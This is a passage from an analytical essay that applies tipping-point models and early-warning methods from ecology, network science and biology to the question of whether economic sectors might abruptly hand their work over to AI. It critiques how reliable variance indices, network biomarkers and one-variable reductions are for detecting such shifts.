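With s = 0.3, the fraction jumps from 23 to 95 percent when λ passes 0.55. To reverse the jump, λ has to fall below 0.45. With s = 0.5, the fraction rises steeply but never jumps, although each sector still tips abruptly.

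Critical slowing down in the aggregate is misleading here. If m approaches the value given by the equation at the rate k, a small deviation decays at the rate k(1 − (J/s)·φ(z)). Without coupling, the decay rate is always k, so the national series shows no slowing while one sector after another tips. With J = 1 and s = 0.5, recovery at λ = 0.5 takes five times as long as without coupling, even though the economy as a whole has no tipping point.

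Physicists use the same kind of model for collective opinion. In the version that *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) describes, people hold one of two opinions, public information slowly pushes everyone the same way, and pairs of people influence each other. Michard and Bouchaud (2005), in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, compared the model with data on birth rates, mobile phone sales and the end of applause in concert halls. The model predicts that among well-connected people, a change that takes half as long has a peak speed only about 1.6 times as high, whereas simply speeding up the same change would double it. The three data sets gave between 1.5 and 1.6, and some applause stopped abruptly, as the model predicts when imitation is strong. This agreement is encouraging but indirect, since Michard and Bouchaud inferred the imitation from the shape of the curves.

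### Smooth does not mean reversible

The equation assumes that a sector returns to its old state as soon as the pressure drops below its threshold, which leaves out hysteresis. Take the uncoupled sectors in the table (J = 0), and suppose each returns only when λ falls 0.5 below the value at which it tipped. When λ reaches 1, half the sectors have tipped. If λ then falls back to 0.5, none of them return, because even the last one to tip returns only below 0.5. Half the sectors are still tipped, compared with 16 percent at the same λ on the way up. The rise would have looked just as smooth if every change had been reversible.

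Van Nes and Scheffer (2005), in *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems*, ran three ecosystem models on a row of patches with different local conditions, such as soil fertility, and slowly increased the stress on all of them. When almost nothing moved between patches, the ecosystem as a whole changed gradually, as the average of many small shifts. But when they reduced the stress again, every patch showed hysteresis. *Effects of quenched disorder on critical transitions in pattern-forming systems* (2016) similarly reports that, in dryland vegetation, fixed local differences made the transition more gradual but also produced hysteresis well before the critical point.

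A smooth curve can also occur when there is no hidden tipping. In *Eluding catastrophic shifts*, Villa Martín, Bonachela and colleagues (2015) simulated a population on square grids of up to about a million sites. Individuals helped each other grow, spread to neighboring sites, and were born and died partly by chance. With moderate noise and spreading, the population collapsed abruptly. The collapse became continuous when the researchers quadrupled the variance of the noise, cut the spreading to a tenth, or made the sites differ at random. In each case the alternative stable states also disappeared, so the population could recover along the same path it had followed as it declined.

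However, the smoother collapses came earlier. In the original grid, the population survived until its growth rate fell to about −0.98 (it can survive a negative rate because individuals help each other). With stronger noise it died out at −0.71, and with less spreading at −0.52. Villa Martín and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between predictability and vulnerability.

Their results may not carry over to an economy. Abrupt collapses never occurred on a line, but in three dimensions they could survive random differences between sites. In more than four dimensions, noise should no longer smooth the transition at all. Chance events at individual sites matter less when sites have neighbors in more directions. An economy in which a few steps connect any two sectors is probably closer to the high-dimensional case. *Demographic noise can promote abrupt transitions in ecological systems*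 (2021) argues that noise from chance births and deaths can also make a transition more abrupt.

A smooth national series could therefore occur whether many sectors have changed irreversibly or none have. In a model, one can reverse the driver and see which sectors return to their earlier state. AI capability is unlikely to fall, so it may be years before anyone can observe this in real sectors. A long outage, a steep price rise or a ban on some use of AI would partly substitute for a fall in capability, but only for someone with separate figures for each sector.

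### When part of the system tips

Coupling between neighbors can also stop a collapse halfway. Bastiaansen, Dijkstra and von der Heydt (2021), in *Partial tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world*, studied the equation

∂y/∂t = D·∂²y/∂x² + y(1 − y²) + μ + ½cos(πx)

Here y is the state of the system at place x, D is how strongly neighboring places pull each other towards the same state, μ is now the stress on the whole region, and the last term makes some places more exposed than others. Without coupling, a place in the low state tips to the high one when its total stress, μ + ½cos(πx), exceeds 0.385. The cosine term adds 0.5 to the stress at the most exposed place, which therefore tips when μ passes −0.115, and subtracts 0.5 at the least exposed place, which tips when μ passes 0.885.

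With weak coupling, the region can be stable with only part of it tipped. The boundary between the tipped and untipped parts settles where neither can spread into the other. Bastiaansen and colleagues found such mixed states in deliberately simple models of the planet's ice cover, ocean convection, the air near the ground, tropical forest and shallow lakes. Mixed states are also easy to see in nature, for example where forest meets savanna.

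Hastings and colleagues call this fragmented tipping. The number of steps depends on how conditions vary from place to place. *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world* (2026) describes a case with eight folds and shows that distributing local stress differently would delay the fifth fold from a stress of 0.32 to 1.0. In *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* (2023), mixtures of forest and savanna stayed stable well past the tipping point of a non-spatial version of the same model. A tipping point calculated for the average place may therefore be wrong for the region.

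Bastiaansen and colleagues warn that critical slowing down may be visible only in the part of the region that is about to tip, so anyone who watches just the total could miss it. They also expect partial tipping to be easier to reverse, because the boundary can move back gradually when conditions improve. Similarly, a sector that had lost its experts might rebuild with people from a sector that still had them, though the sectors in the earlier example could not do this because they were uncoupled.

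### When coupling makes the whole system jump

If D is large enough, or the region small enough, there is no room for a boundary. All places then share nearly the same y, and the local differences in stress average out to zero. The whole region tips at once when μ reaches 0.385. Compared with having no coupling, strong coupling keeps the most exposed places stable for longer but makes the least exposed ones tip much earlier.

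The pattern of local differences matters, not only the strength of the coupling. When van Nes and Scheffer let organisms move between patches and scattered local conditions at random, the overall collapse was still "surprisingly catastrophic", with almost as much hysteresis as in a uniform landscape. When conditions changed smoothly from one end of the row to the other, the response was gradual and hysteresis was much smaller. A likely reason is that every neighborhood in a random landscape contains a similar mix of conditions, so they all tip at about the same stress. By analogy, the handover of work to AI should spread gradually from sector to sector if each sector depends mainly on others about as exposed as itself. An abrupt national shift is more likely if every sector depends on a mix of exposed and sheltered ones.

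*Scaling up our understanding of tipping points* (Kéfi, Saade and colleagues, 2022) reviews how local collapses spread and when species collapse together. A local collapse can spread from patch to patch when movement between patches is strong, but the spread can stall when movement is weak, leaving both states side by side. In models of plants and their pollinators, pollinators are more likely to collapse all at once when they share many of the same plants. A feedback specific to each species tends to produce separate collapses, but one that acts on all species at the same threshold can synchronize them.

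In AI, the counterpart of shared plants is shared suppliers. If most sectors buy from the same few AI companies, a new model changes the pressure on all of them at once, and their thresholds may become more alike, which would lower s in the threshold model. J may also grow, for example if firms find it easier to drop human staff once their suppliers and customers have done so. An economy that starts at J = 1 and s = 0.5 would cross the critical ratio if J rose to 1.3 or if s fell below 0.4. The smooth curve of past years would then be a poor guide to what comes next. No one has measured J or s for AI, so we don't know which side of the critical ratio any real economy is on.

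### Comparing each sector with its own past

Since the average discards so much, it is worth comparing the sectors. Sectors with similar conditions should respond similarly to the driver when they are far from a tipping point. Close to it, small differences in their position produce large differences in response, so the sectors spread out. A snapshot of many sectors could then replace a long time series from one, which would help because time series on AI are short.

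The variance across sectors, the obvious measure, is seriously flawed because it can fall before a tipping point. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) show this in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*. In a network, well-connected nodes get more support from their neighbors than isolated ones, so they settle at a higher level. These permanent differences account for most of the variance. If the links weaken, the well-connected nodes lose the most, so all nodes become more alike and the variance falls even as the network approaches collapse.

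Bandara and colleagues solve this by subtracting each node's baseline, its average state far from the tipping point, before calculating the variance. An example with assumed numbers shows the difference. Four sectors could do 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of their work without AI, partly because they can borrow staff from each other. As this support weakens, the figures fall to 38, 52, 66 and 80 percent.

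| | Values | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 667 |
| After | 38, 52, 66, 80 | 327 |
| Change from each sector's baseline | −2, −8, −14, −20 | 60 |

The ordinary variance halves, while the variance of the changes rises from 0 to 60.

The method was tested on four models: a network of coupled systems with two stable states each, species that help each other, an epidemic, and genes that regulate each other. The driver was either the strength of the links or an outside stress, and it was either raised or lowered. This gave ten conditions, each run on 40 networks. The baseline was the average over the first five values of the driver. A warning counted as successful if the variance rose significantly more steeply after some breakpoint than before it.

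With the baseline subtracted, this happened in at least 85 percent of the networks in eight of the ten conditions, and in 60 percent in the worst condition. With the ordinary variance, it happened in at most 20 percent of the networks in the conditions where the links weakened. Results were similar when Bandara and colleagues added the data one step at a time, as someone monitoring a real system would have to. In every condition, 200 measurements from a single node did worse than one snapshot of the whole network at each value of the driver. Using about 20 percent of the nodes worked nearly as well as using all of them, and how those nodes were chosen made little difference.

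These results are strong, but they all come from simulations that contained a tipping point. They show how often the method detects one, but provide much less evidence about false alarms. The statistical test rules out a variance that rises in a straight line, but ordinary adoption can easily produce one that accelerates. If the AI share in each sector grows steadily but at its own speed, the gaps between sectors grow in proportion to time and the variance in proportion to time squared. If the speeds have a standard deviation of half a percentage point a month, the variance of the changes is 25 after ten months and 100 after twenty, even though no sector is near a tipping point.

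The small number of sectors also limits the method. Bandara and colleagues' example networks have between 29 and 6,927 nodes. If the changes follow a bell curve, the standard error of a variance is about 32 percent of its value with 20 sectors, and about 82 percent with a fifth of them, or four sectors. Occupations or individual firms would be better units than broad sectors. The test also requires at least four snapshots on each side of the breakpoint, which takes two years with a quarterly survey.

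### What would count as a baseline now?

The baseline has to come from a time when every sector was still far from tipping. That time has most clearly passed in software development, at least in companies where AI already writes most of the code. A baseline measured there today would include the change the analyst is trying to detect. In the example with four sectors, an analyst who started after the fall would take 38, 52, 66 and 80 as the baseline, and the variance of the changes would start again from zero.

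AI's share of decisions was zero in every sector before AI arrived, so subtracting that baseline changes nothing, and the method is no better than the ordinary variance for this measure. It helps with quantities that already differed between sectors before AI, above all the capacity to work without it. Old records can sometimes supply the baseline. The Polish colonoscopy centers, for example, had their doctors' detection rates from the three months before the software was introduced. A bank could use its loan officers' error rates and processing times from before it introduced AI, provided that the loans it receives now are comparable and that it still tests its officers without AI.

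Where no such records exist, a similar workplace that has not adopted AI could serve as the baseline instead. This brings back part of the original problem, because permanent differences between the two workplaces would remain in the data. Workplaces without AI also become harder to find each year, and those that remain may be unusual in other ways.

Sectors that have already tipped need separate treatment. Bandara and colleagues sensibly stop their analysis at the first tipping event. If one of 20 sectors has lost 60 points of capacity and the others none, the variance of the changes is 180, compared with 25 when sectors typically differ by five points. That sector would hide any warning from the other 19. An analyst would have to leave it out and start again with the rest, but would first need evidence that it has tipped, which means showing that it does not recover when the pressure eases.

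## Can the sectors that will tip first be identified?

A warning from one sector is much clearer in that sector's own figures than in a national average, but you have to know in advance which sector to watch. Biologists face the same problem when they search thousands of genes for the few that may warn of a disease before it develops.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting early-warning signals for sudden deterioration of complex diseases*, proposed looking for a dynamical network biomarker. An ordinary biomarker is a substance whose level differs between sick and healthy people. A dynamical network biomarker is a group of genes or proteins whose fluctuations change shortly before the body tips into disease. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Pathway mapping and development of disease-specific biomarkers*, list three signs. The members of the group fluctuate more, they become more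 strongly correlated with each other, and they become less correlated with everything outside the group. One index combines all three:

I = SD_d · PCC_d / PCC_o

SD_d is the members' average standard deviation. PCC_d is the average Pearson correlation coefficient between members, and PCC_o is the average between members and non-members, both ignoring sign. Suppose a group starts with a standard deviation of 1 and correlations of 0.3 both between members and with non-members, so I = 1 × 0.3/0.3 = 1. If the standard deviation then doubles while the internal correlation rises to 0.8 and the external one falls to 0.1, I rises to 2 × 0.8/0.1 = 16.

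The three signs are not independent evidence. Suppose 20 sectors each have a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from national shocks, so any two have a correlation of 0.3. Four of them then approach a shared tipping point, and slow movements along the critical direction raise the variance of each from 1 to 4 and its standard deviation from 1 to 2. The covariance between any two of the four rises from 0.3 to 3.3, so their correlation rises to 3.3/4, or 0.83. Their covariance with the other sectors stays at 0.3, but the correlation falls to 0.3/2, or 0.15, because their own variance has grown. The index rises from 1 to 11, entirely because of the same slow movements.

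The index also requires a group. If a single sector tips alone, there is no other member for it to correlate with.

### A warning from four mice

*Detecting early-warning signals of type 1 diabetes and its leading biomolecular networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to a strain of mice that develops diabetes. The study used existing data on gene activity in the lymph nodes around the pancreas of 35 mice at six ages, with four to seven mice per age. It used differences between mice of the same age in place of fluctuations over time. At each age, a clustering program grouped genes whose activity rose and fell together, and the researchers kept the group with the highest index.

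The index peaked at 10 days, for a group of 95 genes in seven mice, and at 8 weeks, for a group of 96 genes in four mice. Earlier research had found that immune cells gather around the insulin-producing tissue at 3 to 4 weeks, and that blood sugar rises sharply from about 12 weeks. The next ages sampled after the peaks were 4 and 12 weeks, so each peak came one sampled age before a known change.

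Four mice are far too few to measure correlations. With four measurements, the correlation between two unrelated quantities that follow bell curves is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Among 10,000 unrelated genes, one could therefore find about 127 that all had correlations above 0.9 with each other, so a tightly correlated group of 96 genes is unsurprising even if the genes are unrelated. To see where the 127 comes from, subtract each gene's average from its four measurements and scale the results, which gives a point on a sphere. The correlation between two genes is the cosine of the angle between their points. The region within 12.9° of any spot covers 1.27 percent of the sphere, and any two points in it are at most 25.8° apart, so their correlation is at least 0.9.

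Liu and colleagues allowed for the small samples by setting a threshold that only 5 percent of unrelated pairs would exceed, about 0.9 for four mice. But the threshold controls errors for single pairs, and the program searched for whole groups.

The researchers also already knew when the disease begins. Two ages drawn at random from the six would match the known changes as well only one time in 15, which gives the method some support. But the researchers had already seen the scores when they decided to count two peaks, so the true odds of a chance match are hard to judge. Predicting the onset in new mice would be a better test.

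Vafaee (2016), in *Using Multi-objective Optimization to Identify Dynamical Network Biomarkers as Early-warning Signals*, looked for such a group in the lungs of mice that had inhaled a toxic gas, and selected 16 genes from 304. There are about 1.7 × 10²⁶ ways to choose 16 genes from 304, too many for a computer to try. Vafaee instead used an algorithm that gradually improves a set of random guesses. The algorithm found a warning four hours after exposure. The most severe injury was already known to occur between 4 and 12 hours.

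This search relied on hindsight even earlier, in the choice of genes. The 304 genes were those, out of 13,214, whose activity changed strongly at some point in the experiment, possibly after the injury had developed. Vafaee then compared the groups that the algorithm found with random groups of the same size. But the best group found by a search will usually score higher than random groups even if the data are pure noise. Repeating the entire search on shuffled data would be a fairer test.

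Luonan Chen, Liu and colleagues (2012) described their method as working "even with only a small number of samples". Peng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), who also included Chen, wrote in *DNFE* that most traditional methods of this type lack robustness when there are many variables and few samples.

### Which part of a network tips next

Another line of research starts from the network itself and asks which nodes are worth watching. MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023), in *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, simulated 23 networks, including a social network of dolphins. Ten of them had clear multistage transitions, in which some nodes tip earlier than others with long stable periods in between. Each node i followed the equation

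dx_i/dt = −(x_i − 1)(x_i − 4)(x_i − 7) + D·R_i + noise

Here R_i is the sum of the states of node i's neighbors, and D is the strength of the links. Without links, a node has two stable states, 1 and 7. A linked node in the lower state tips to the upper one when D·R_i exceeds about 10.4, because the lower state then disappears in a fold bifurcation.

The sectors with the highest R_i should therefore tip first, but R_i changes as other sectors tip. Suppose one sector has ten neighbors and another has four, all with values near 1. The first has an R_i of about 10 and the second about 4, so the first is closer to tipping. If two of the second sector's neighbors then tip to about 7, its R_i rises to about 2 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 16, and it is now closer to tipping than the first.

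MacLaren and colleagues picked the five untipped nodes with the highest R_i, updating the choice at every step, and used Kendall's τ to measure how steadily each warning signal rose before a transition. In the ten multistage networks, these five nodes did better on average than all of the roughly 100 nodes together, on all five signals tested. For the average standard deviation, τ was 0.87 with the five nodes and about 0.8 with all nodes. In the two networks studied most closely, neither five random nodes nor nodes that had already tipped gave a useful warning. This is because, in the model's equation, stronger links move a node in the upper state further from its own tipping point and make it recover faster, which hides the slowing in other nodes.

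The best choice was the opposite when all nodes started in the upper state and the links weakened. The researchers added a constant stress of −15, so a node stayed in the upper state only while D·R_i was above about 4.6. The nodes with the least support from their neighbors fell first and gave the best warning.

This probably explains why an earlier study by Aparicio and colleagues, which recommended watching nodes with few links, seems to disagree. MacLaren and colleagues point out that this study modeled species loss, so its nodes started high and fell. They also calculated that study's measure of how suitable its recommended nodes were, where values closer to zero are better. In the dolphin network, it was 0.007 for falling nodes and 0.030 for rising ones, as their explanation predicts. In the other network, the values were nearly the same, at 0.038 and 0.042.

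Nobody knows which of two patterns human influence follows, and both could occur in the same economy. If firms that rely on AI push their suppliers and customers to do the same, the sectors with the most links to those that have already tipped will tip next. If sectors preserve their human capacity by lending each other staff, the sectors with the least support will tip next.

### When the choice matters

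The choice of which nodes to monitor made little difference in the simulations by Bandara and colleagues. This is most likely because they monitored about 20 percent of each network and stopped at the first tipping event, so there were no tipped nodes to hide the signal. MacLaren and colleagues monitored about 5 percent and continued through several stages.

Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, show how the number of nodes matters. They simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators that start moving in step when the links between them become strong enough. This transition isn't a fold, so the results may not carry over in detail. The table shows the percentage of 900 runs in which the fluctuations of the chosen nodes gave a warning before the transition.

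| How the nodes were chosen | 3 to 5 nodes | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fluctuations, 90% of the way to the transition | 100% | 100% |
| Largest fluctuations, 50% of the way | 88% | 98% |
| Most links | 91% | 97% |
| At random | 82% | 94% |
| Fewest links | 35% | 52% |

Doubling the number of nodes reduced the gap between the best choice of nodes and a random one from 18 points to 6. The choice mattered much more with a weaker signal, which measured how closely the chosen nodes moved together. Using this signal with 3 to 5 nodes, the best choice gave a warning in 90 percent of runs, compared with 38 percent for a random choice.

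A bad choice of nodes performed much worse than a random one. If we don't know in which direction sectors influence each other, monitoring ten random sectors may therefore be safer than monitoring five chosen by a theory that could have the direction backwards. The best rule in the table is also hard to use, because it requires observing every node once when the transition is already close. Kato and Masuda could not measure false alarms, because every run contained a transition.

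If the links are unknown, large fluctuations are a better guide than strong correlations. In the study by MacLaren and colleagues, the five nodes with the largest standard deviations did about as well as those with the highest R_i. Nodes chosen for their correlations did reasonably well in the dolphin network but poorly in the other main example. However, standard deviations calculated from only the first ten measurements were a much poorer guide for choosing nodes.

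*Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (Yu, MacLaren and Masuda, 2025) helps explain this difference. With L independent measurements, the standard error of a variance is √(2/(L − 1)) times its value. The paper's formula for covariances implies a standard error of √((1 + 1/ρ²)/(L − 1)) times the value, where ρ is the correlation between the two nodes. With 100 measurements and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 14 percent for the variance and 35 percent for the covariance.

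A covariance could still be the better signal if it rose enough to make up for this. To find out, Yu and colleagues used an index d from their group's earlier work, which divides the change in a signal between two conditions by its uncertainty:

d = |μ₁ − μ₂|/√(var₁ + var₂)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the signal's expected values far from the tipping point and close to it, and var₁ and var₂ are its sampling variances. In a chain of four nodes whose two end nodes received much weaker shocks than the middle ones, the variances of the end nodes gave a d of 7.8. Adding the covariance between them lowered it to 6.8. When the shocks were equally strong, the middle nodes were the better choice. Simulations of larger networks also favored variances. This is a problem for the index of Chen, Liu and colleagues, since two of its three parts are correlations.

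The best choice of panel also depends on its purpose. *Observing network dynamics through sentinel nodes* (MacLaren, Barzel and Masuda, 2025) describes how to estimate the average state of a network from a few nodes. In a network of 62 dolphins, four were enough to follow the average through all stages of a transition. But the best single dolphin wasn't in the best pair, trio or group of four, because members of a good group balance each other's deviations from the average. The best groups also tended to exclude the nodes with the most links. MacLaren and colleagues warn that nodes chosen for early warning are unlikely to be representative, so a government that wanted both a warning and a national estimate would need two panels.

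The states of a few nodes can sometimes be used to estimate the states of all the others. Masuda, Eldo and Bandara (2026), in *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes*, trained programs to do this on 14 networks with 17 sets of equations. One program used the states of four dolphins in a network of 62 to estimate the spread of an infection among all of them, with a typical error of 0.4 percent of the full range. When the same program estimated brain-like activity on the same network, the error was 5.5 percent. Within a group of 11 of the 17 sets of equations, programs trained on one set generally worked on the others, but every program trained on a single set had an error of about 28 percent or more on at least one of the other 16.

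Both methods learn from simulations in which every node is visible under many conditions. An economy has only one history and its equations are unknown, so nobody can yet tell whether a program trained on a model would work on real sectors.

### A panel of 20 sectors

Fallback capacity is a reasonable variable for a government applying the index of Chen, Liu and colleagues to 20 sectors. It is measured as the percentage of standard cases that staff complete correctly on randomly chosen days without AI. The analyst would subtract each sector's pre-AI result from its later results. AI's share of decisions would be easier to collect, but its steep upward trend would dominate the correlations.

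The index needs many independent observations. With 20 observations, unrelated sectors have an average correlation of about 0.18 by chance (ignoring signs), and the largest of the 190 correlations between pairs is typically about 0.6. A true external correlation of 0.1 would look like 0.2, so the index in the first example would reach only 8 instead of 16. With 100 observations, chance correlations average 0.08, the largest is about 0.3, and the index reaches about 14.

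A time series yields only about one independent observation per recovery time. If capacity takes 24 months to recover, collecting 100 independent observations would take about 200 years.

The mouse study suggests a way around this. Each mouse provided one value for every gene, and each region of a country could provide one value for every sector. Testing 100 regions at the same time would give 100 observations. This works only if the regions are about equally close to tipping and don't influence each other much. Neighboring regions share employers and labor markets, so fewer than 100 of the observations would be independent.

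If capacity is around 80 percent and regions typically differ by 5 percentage points, each sector in each region needs about 640 test cases, the same as the number of planted errors the bank would have needed each month. One round of testing across 20 sectors and 100 regions would then take 1.28 million cases. A round every six months would be frequent enough for a quantity that takes two years to recover. Testing only five sectors would reduce each round to 320,000 cases, but the government would have to choose the five without knowing how the sectors influence each other.

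With 20 sectors, a computer can easily check all 4,845 possible groups of four, but some of them will look alarming by chance. The analyst should therefore search for the group in 50 of the regions and calculate its index in the other 50. This leaves fewer observations for each step, but the search doesn't bias the second result.

A new AI model could also raise the correlations without bringing any sector closer to a tipping point. Suppose it reaches all 20 sectors at once, but only half the regions have switched to it by the time of the test. Offices that switch also retire their old software, so their staff complete 10 percentage points fewer cases on days without AI, which is twice the usual standard deviation of 5 points. This gap between the two halves adds the equivalent of one usual variance to the variance of every sector and to the covariance of every pair. If the correlations were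 0.3 before, they rise to (0.3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.65. The same would happen in a series over time if the model were released halfway through the window.

An analyst who watched only the correlations would raise a false alarm. The index is less misleading, rising only from 1 to 1.4, because external correlations rise as much as internal ones. But most AI models are more useful in some sectors than others. If only four sectors adopt the new model, their correlation with each other rises to 0.65 while their correlation with the rest falls to 0.21. The index then reaches 1.41 × 0.65/0.21, or more than 4, and all three of its parts change as they would before a tipping point.

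If each region records when it switched to the new model, the analyst can average the regions with and without it separately, then subtract each group's average from its regions' values before computing the correlations. In this example, that would bring the correlations back to 0.3. If the correlations within a group stayed high, the switching dates alone could not explain them, but differences in how heavily regions used the new model still might.

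## Can a network of sectors be reduced to one variable?

Testing 20 sectors in 100 regions twice a year would be expensive. It would be much simpler to combine the sectors into one number that behaves like a single state variable, because the one-variable theory of recovery would then apply. An ordinary average generally doesn't behave this way, but *Universal resilience patterns in complex networks* (Gao, Barzel and Barabási, 2016) proposes a weighted average, called the effective state, that approximately does.

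### From many equations to one

Suppose each sector i has a state x_i, such as how much of its work people could do without AI. Gao and colleagues start from

dx_i/dt = F(x_i) + Σ_j A_ij·G(x_i, x_j)

F describes how a sector changes on its own, and G describes how one sector affects another. Both are the same for every sector. A_ij is how strongly sector j affects sector i. A sector's incoming strength, s_in, is the sum of all influences on it, and its outgoing strength, s_out, is the sum of its influences on others. The table shows an example with assumed numbers.

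| | Influence of sector 1 | Influence of sector 2 | Influence of sector 3 | Incoming strength | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sector 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| On sector 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.8 |
| On sector 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Outgoing strength | 1 | 2 | 5 | | |

The effective state weights each sector by its outgoing strength. With ⟨ ⟩ for the average over all sectors,

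x_eff = ⟨s_out·x⟩/⟨s_out⟩

The weighted mean here is (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3)/8 = 0.5. The plain mean is higher, at 0.67, because it gives no extra weight to sector 3, which has the most influence and the lowest state.

Reducing the full set of equations to one equation for x_eff takes four approximations, which Kundu, Kori and Masuda (2022) state in *Accuracy of a one-dimensional reduction of dynamical systems on networks*.

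1. All sectors have similar neighbors. The total influence on sector i becomes s_in times the network-wide average of G(x_i, x_j), weighted by outgoing strength. In the example, the average state of the neighbors is really 0.38 for sector 1, 0.40 for sector 2 and 0.83 for sector 3, but the approximation uses 0.5 for all of them. The error is large partly because no sector is its own neighbor, which matters less in a big network.

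2. The average effect of the neighbors equals the effect of an average neighbor, so G(x_i, x_eff) replaces the average of G(x_i, x_j). This is exact if G is linear in x_j. If G contained x_j², the weighted average of the squares would be 0.32, but the square of the average is only 0.25.

3. The average of F(x_i) equals F(x_eff). This step comes after taking the weighted average of both sides of the equation, which turns the left side into dx_eff/dt. It is exact if F is linear. But if F and G were both linear, the system could not have two separate stable states, so a model with a tipping point always has some curvature to cause errors.

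4. A sector's incoming strength is unrelated to its state, so the average of s_in·G(x_i, x_eff) becomes the average of s_in times G(x_eff, x_eff). In the example, the weighted average of s_in·x is 1.31, and the product of the two separate averages is 1.19.

What remains is

dx/dt = F(x) + βG(x, x)

with x = x_eff and β = β_eff = ⟨s_in·s_out⟩/⟨s_out⟩. In the example, β_eff = (3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 5)/8 = 2.375. This is less than the average strength of 2.67 because the sector that influences others most is itself influenced least. Gao and colleagues show that β_eff is higher in dense networks, and in uneven networks if the influential nodes also receive a lot of influence.

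### The critical value may give no warning

Gao and colleagues tested the reduction on fourteen networks of species that help each other, such as plants that share pollinators. They simulated the loss of plants, the loss of pollinators and a general weakening of the links. The results varied widely. One network, for example, lost its resilience after anywhere between 30 and 70 percent of its nodes had disappeared, depending on the order in which they were removed. But when they plotted the results against β_eff, the points fell close to a single curve with a critical value of 6.97.

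With the values used in the study, the reduced equation is

dx/dt = 0.1 + x(1 − x/5)(x − 1) + βx²/(5 + x)

For every positive β, the equation has a stable state in which species are abundant. It also has a stable state in which they are scarce, but only when β is below 6.97. The abundant state doesn't disappear at 6.97, so recovery from small losses shows nothing unusual there. The following times come from solving the equation and are in its own unit of time.

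| β | Recovery time after a small loss | Time to recover from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 21 |
| 7.1 | 0.07 | 63 |
| 5 | 0.09 | never |

The critical value therefore matters for systems that have lost nearly everything. If human influence followed this equation, sectors would recover quickly from small setbacks on both sides of 6.97, so their recovery times would give no warning. Recovery would slow only in a sector trying to rebuild from almost nothing.

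The same reduction gives a different result for a model of genes that activate each other. Its equation is dx/dt = −x + βx²/(1 + x²), and the active state vanishes in a fold at β = 2. The recovery rate in the active state is √(1 − 4/β²), which falls from 0.87 at β = 4 to 0.60 at β = 2.5 and 0.22 at β = 2.05. In this model, slower recovery from small setbacks would give a warning. Whether the effective state slows down before the critical value therefore depends on F and G, which nobody knows for human influence.

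### How accurate is the reduction?

Gao and colleagues plotted their ecological results on logarithmic axes, where an error of 10 or 20 percent is hard to see. Kundu and colleagues measured the errors in five models on two 500-node networks. Every node had eight links in one network, while nodes in the other averaged about eight, with a few having far more than the rest. The team removed nodes one by one in random order and compared the effective state of the full network with the reduced equation's prediction.

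| Model | Approximations that are not exact | Did the reduction locate the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Double-well (two stable states per node) | Averaging F | No |
| Epidemic | Separating incoming strength from state | Yes |
| Gene regulation | Using an average neighbor | Yes |
| Competing and cooperating species (Lotka–Volterra) | Averaging F, separating incoming strength from state | The model has none |
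| Species that help each other | All three | No |

(The table leaves out the assumption of similar neighbors, because Kundu and colleagues chose networks in which it should hold.)

In four of the five models, the error depended mainly on how much the nodes' states differed. In the gene regulation model, it depended more on how much the nodes' effects on other nodes differed, because genes with very different activity can have almost the same effect once that effect saturates. The even network gave smaller errors in all five models.

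However, the reduction can be inaccurate near the threshold even when the states are similar. In the model of species that help each other, the standard deviation of the states was always below 18 percent of their mean, but the reduction still put the threshold in the wrong place. In both this model and the double-well model, errors were small except near the threshold. A reduced equation that has tracked an economy well for years might therefore become unreliable near a tipping point, when a warning is most needed.

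The errors can also change the conclusion. In *Generalized dimension reduction approach for heterogeneous networked systems with time-delay*, Ma, Korniss and colleagues (2023) simulated a very uneven network in which every node settled in the active state, while the one-variable equation predicted a collapse. They got the right answer by dividing the nodes into four clusters with similar numbers of links and using one variable for each cluster. They needed the most clusters near the tipping point.

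More variables don't always solve the problem. In a network of 100 nodes with three communities, Ma and colleagues found three separate jumps, but a three-variable version reproduced only two of them. Adding clusters hardly helped, because the clusters reflected the number of links rather than the communities. *Compressing Complexity* (2026), a review of reduction methods, also warns that accuracy falls in networks with strongly separated groups. An economy would have this structure if banks mostly influenced banks and hospitals mostly influenced hospitals.

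The reduction can't represent imitation, a common kind of influence in which each sector moves toward the states of the others, so that G(x_i, x_j) = x_j − x_i. Then G(x, x) is zero, and the reduced equation contains no influence between sectors. But in the three-sector example, imitation would raise x_eff at a rate of 0.16, because sector 3 has the largest weight and moves toward the higher states of the other two. The model of partial tipping by Bastiaansen and colleagues has this kind of coupling, so reducing it to x_eff would miss the effect they studied.

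### Weights that depend on whom a sector influences

Gao and colleagues count how much influence a sector has, but not whether it goes to other influential sectors. Laurence, Doyon and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral dimension reduction of complex dynamical networks*, derived the weights from the requirement that the weighted average should follow an equation of its own. This works, to a good approximation, only if the weights a_i satisfy

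Σ_i A_ij·a_i = α·a_j

Each sector's weight is proportional to the sum of the weights of the sectors it influences, each multiplied by the strength of its link. These weights form an eigenvector of the network, and Laurence and colleagues use the one with the largest α. In the three-sector example, α is 2.5 and the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, compared with 1 : 2 : 5 for the effective state. Sector 3 counts for less because it influences only the two less important sectors. The weighted state rises from 0.5 to 0.57.

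To see whether this helps, suppose the three sectors follow the gene-regulation equation and all links between them slowly weaken. (The biology is irrelevant here. The equation is just a convenient one with a fold.)

| | All three equations | Effective state | Eigenvector weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate at the start | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Loss of link strength that causes tipping | 20% | 16% | 20% |

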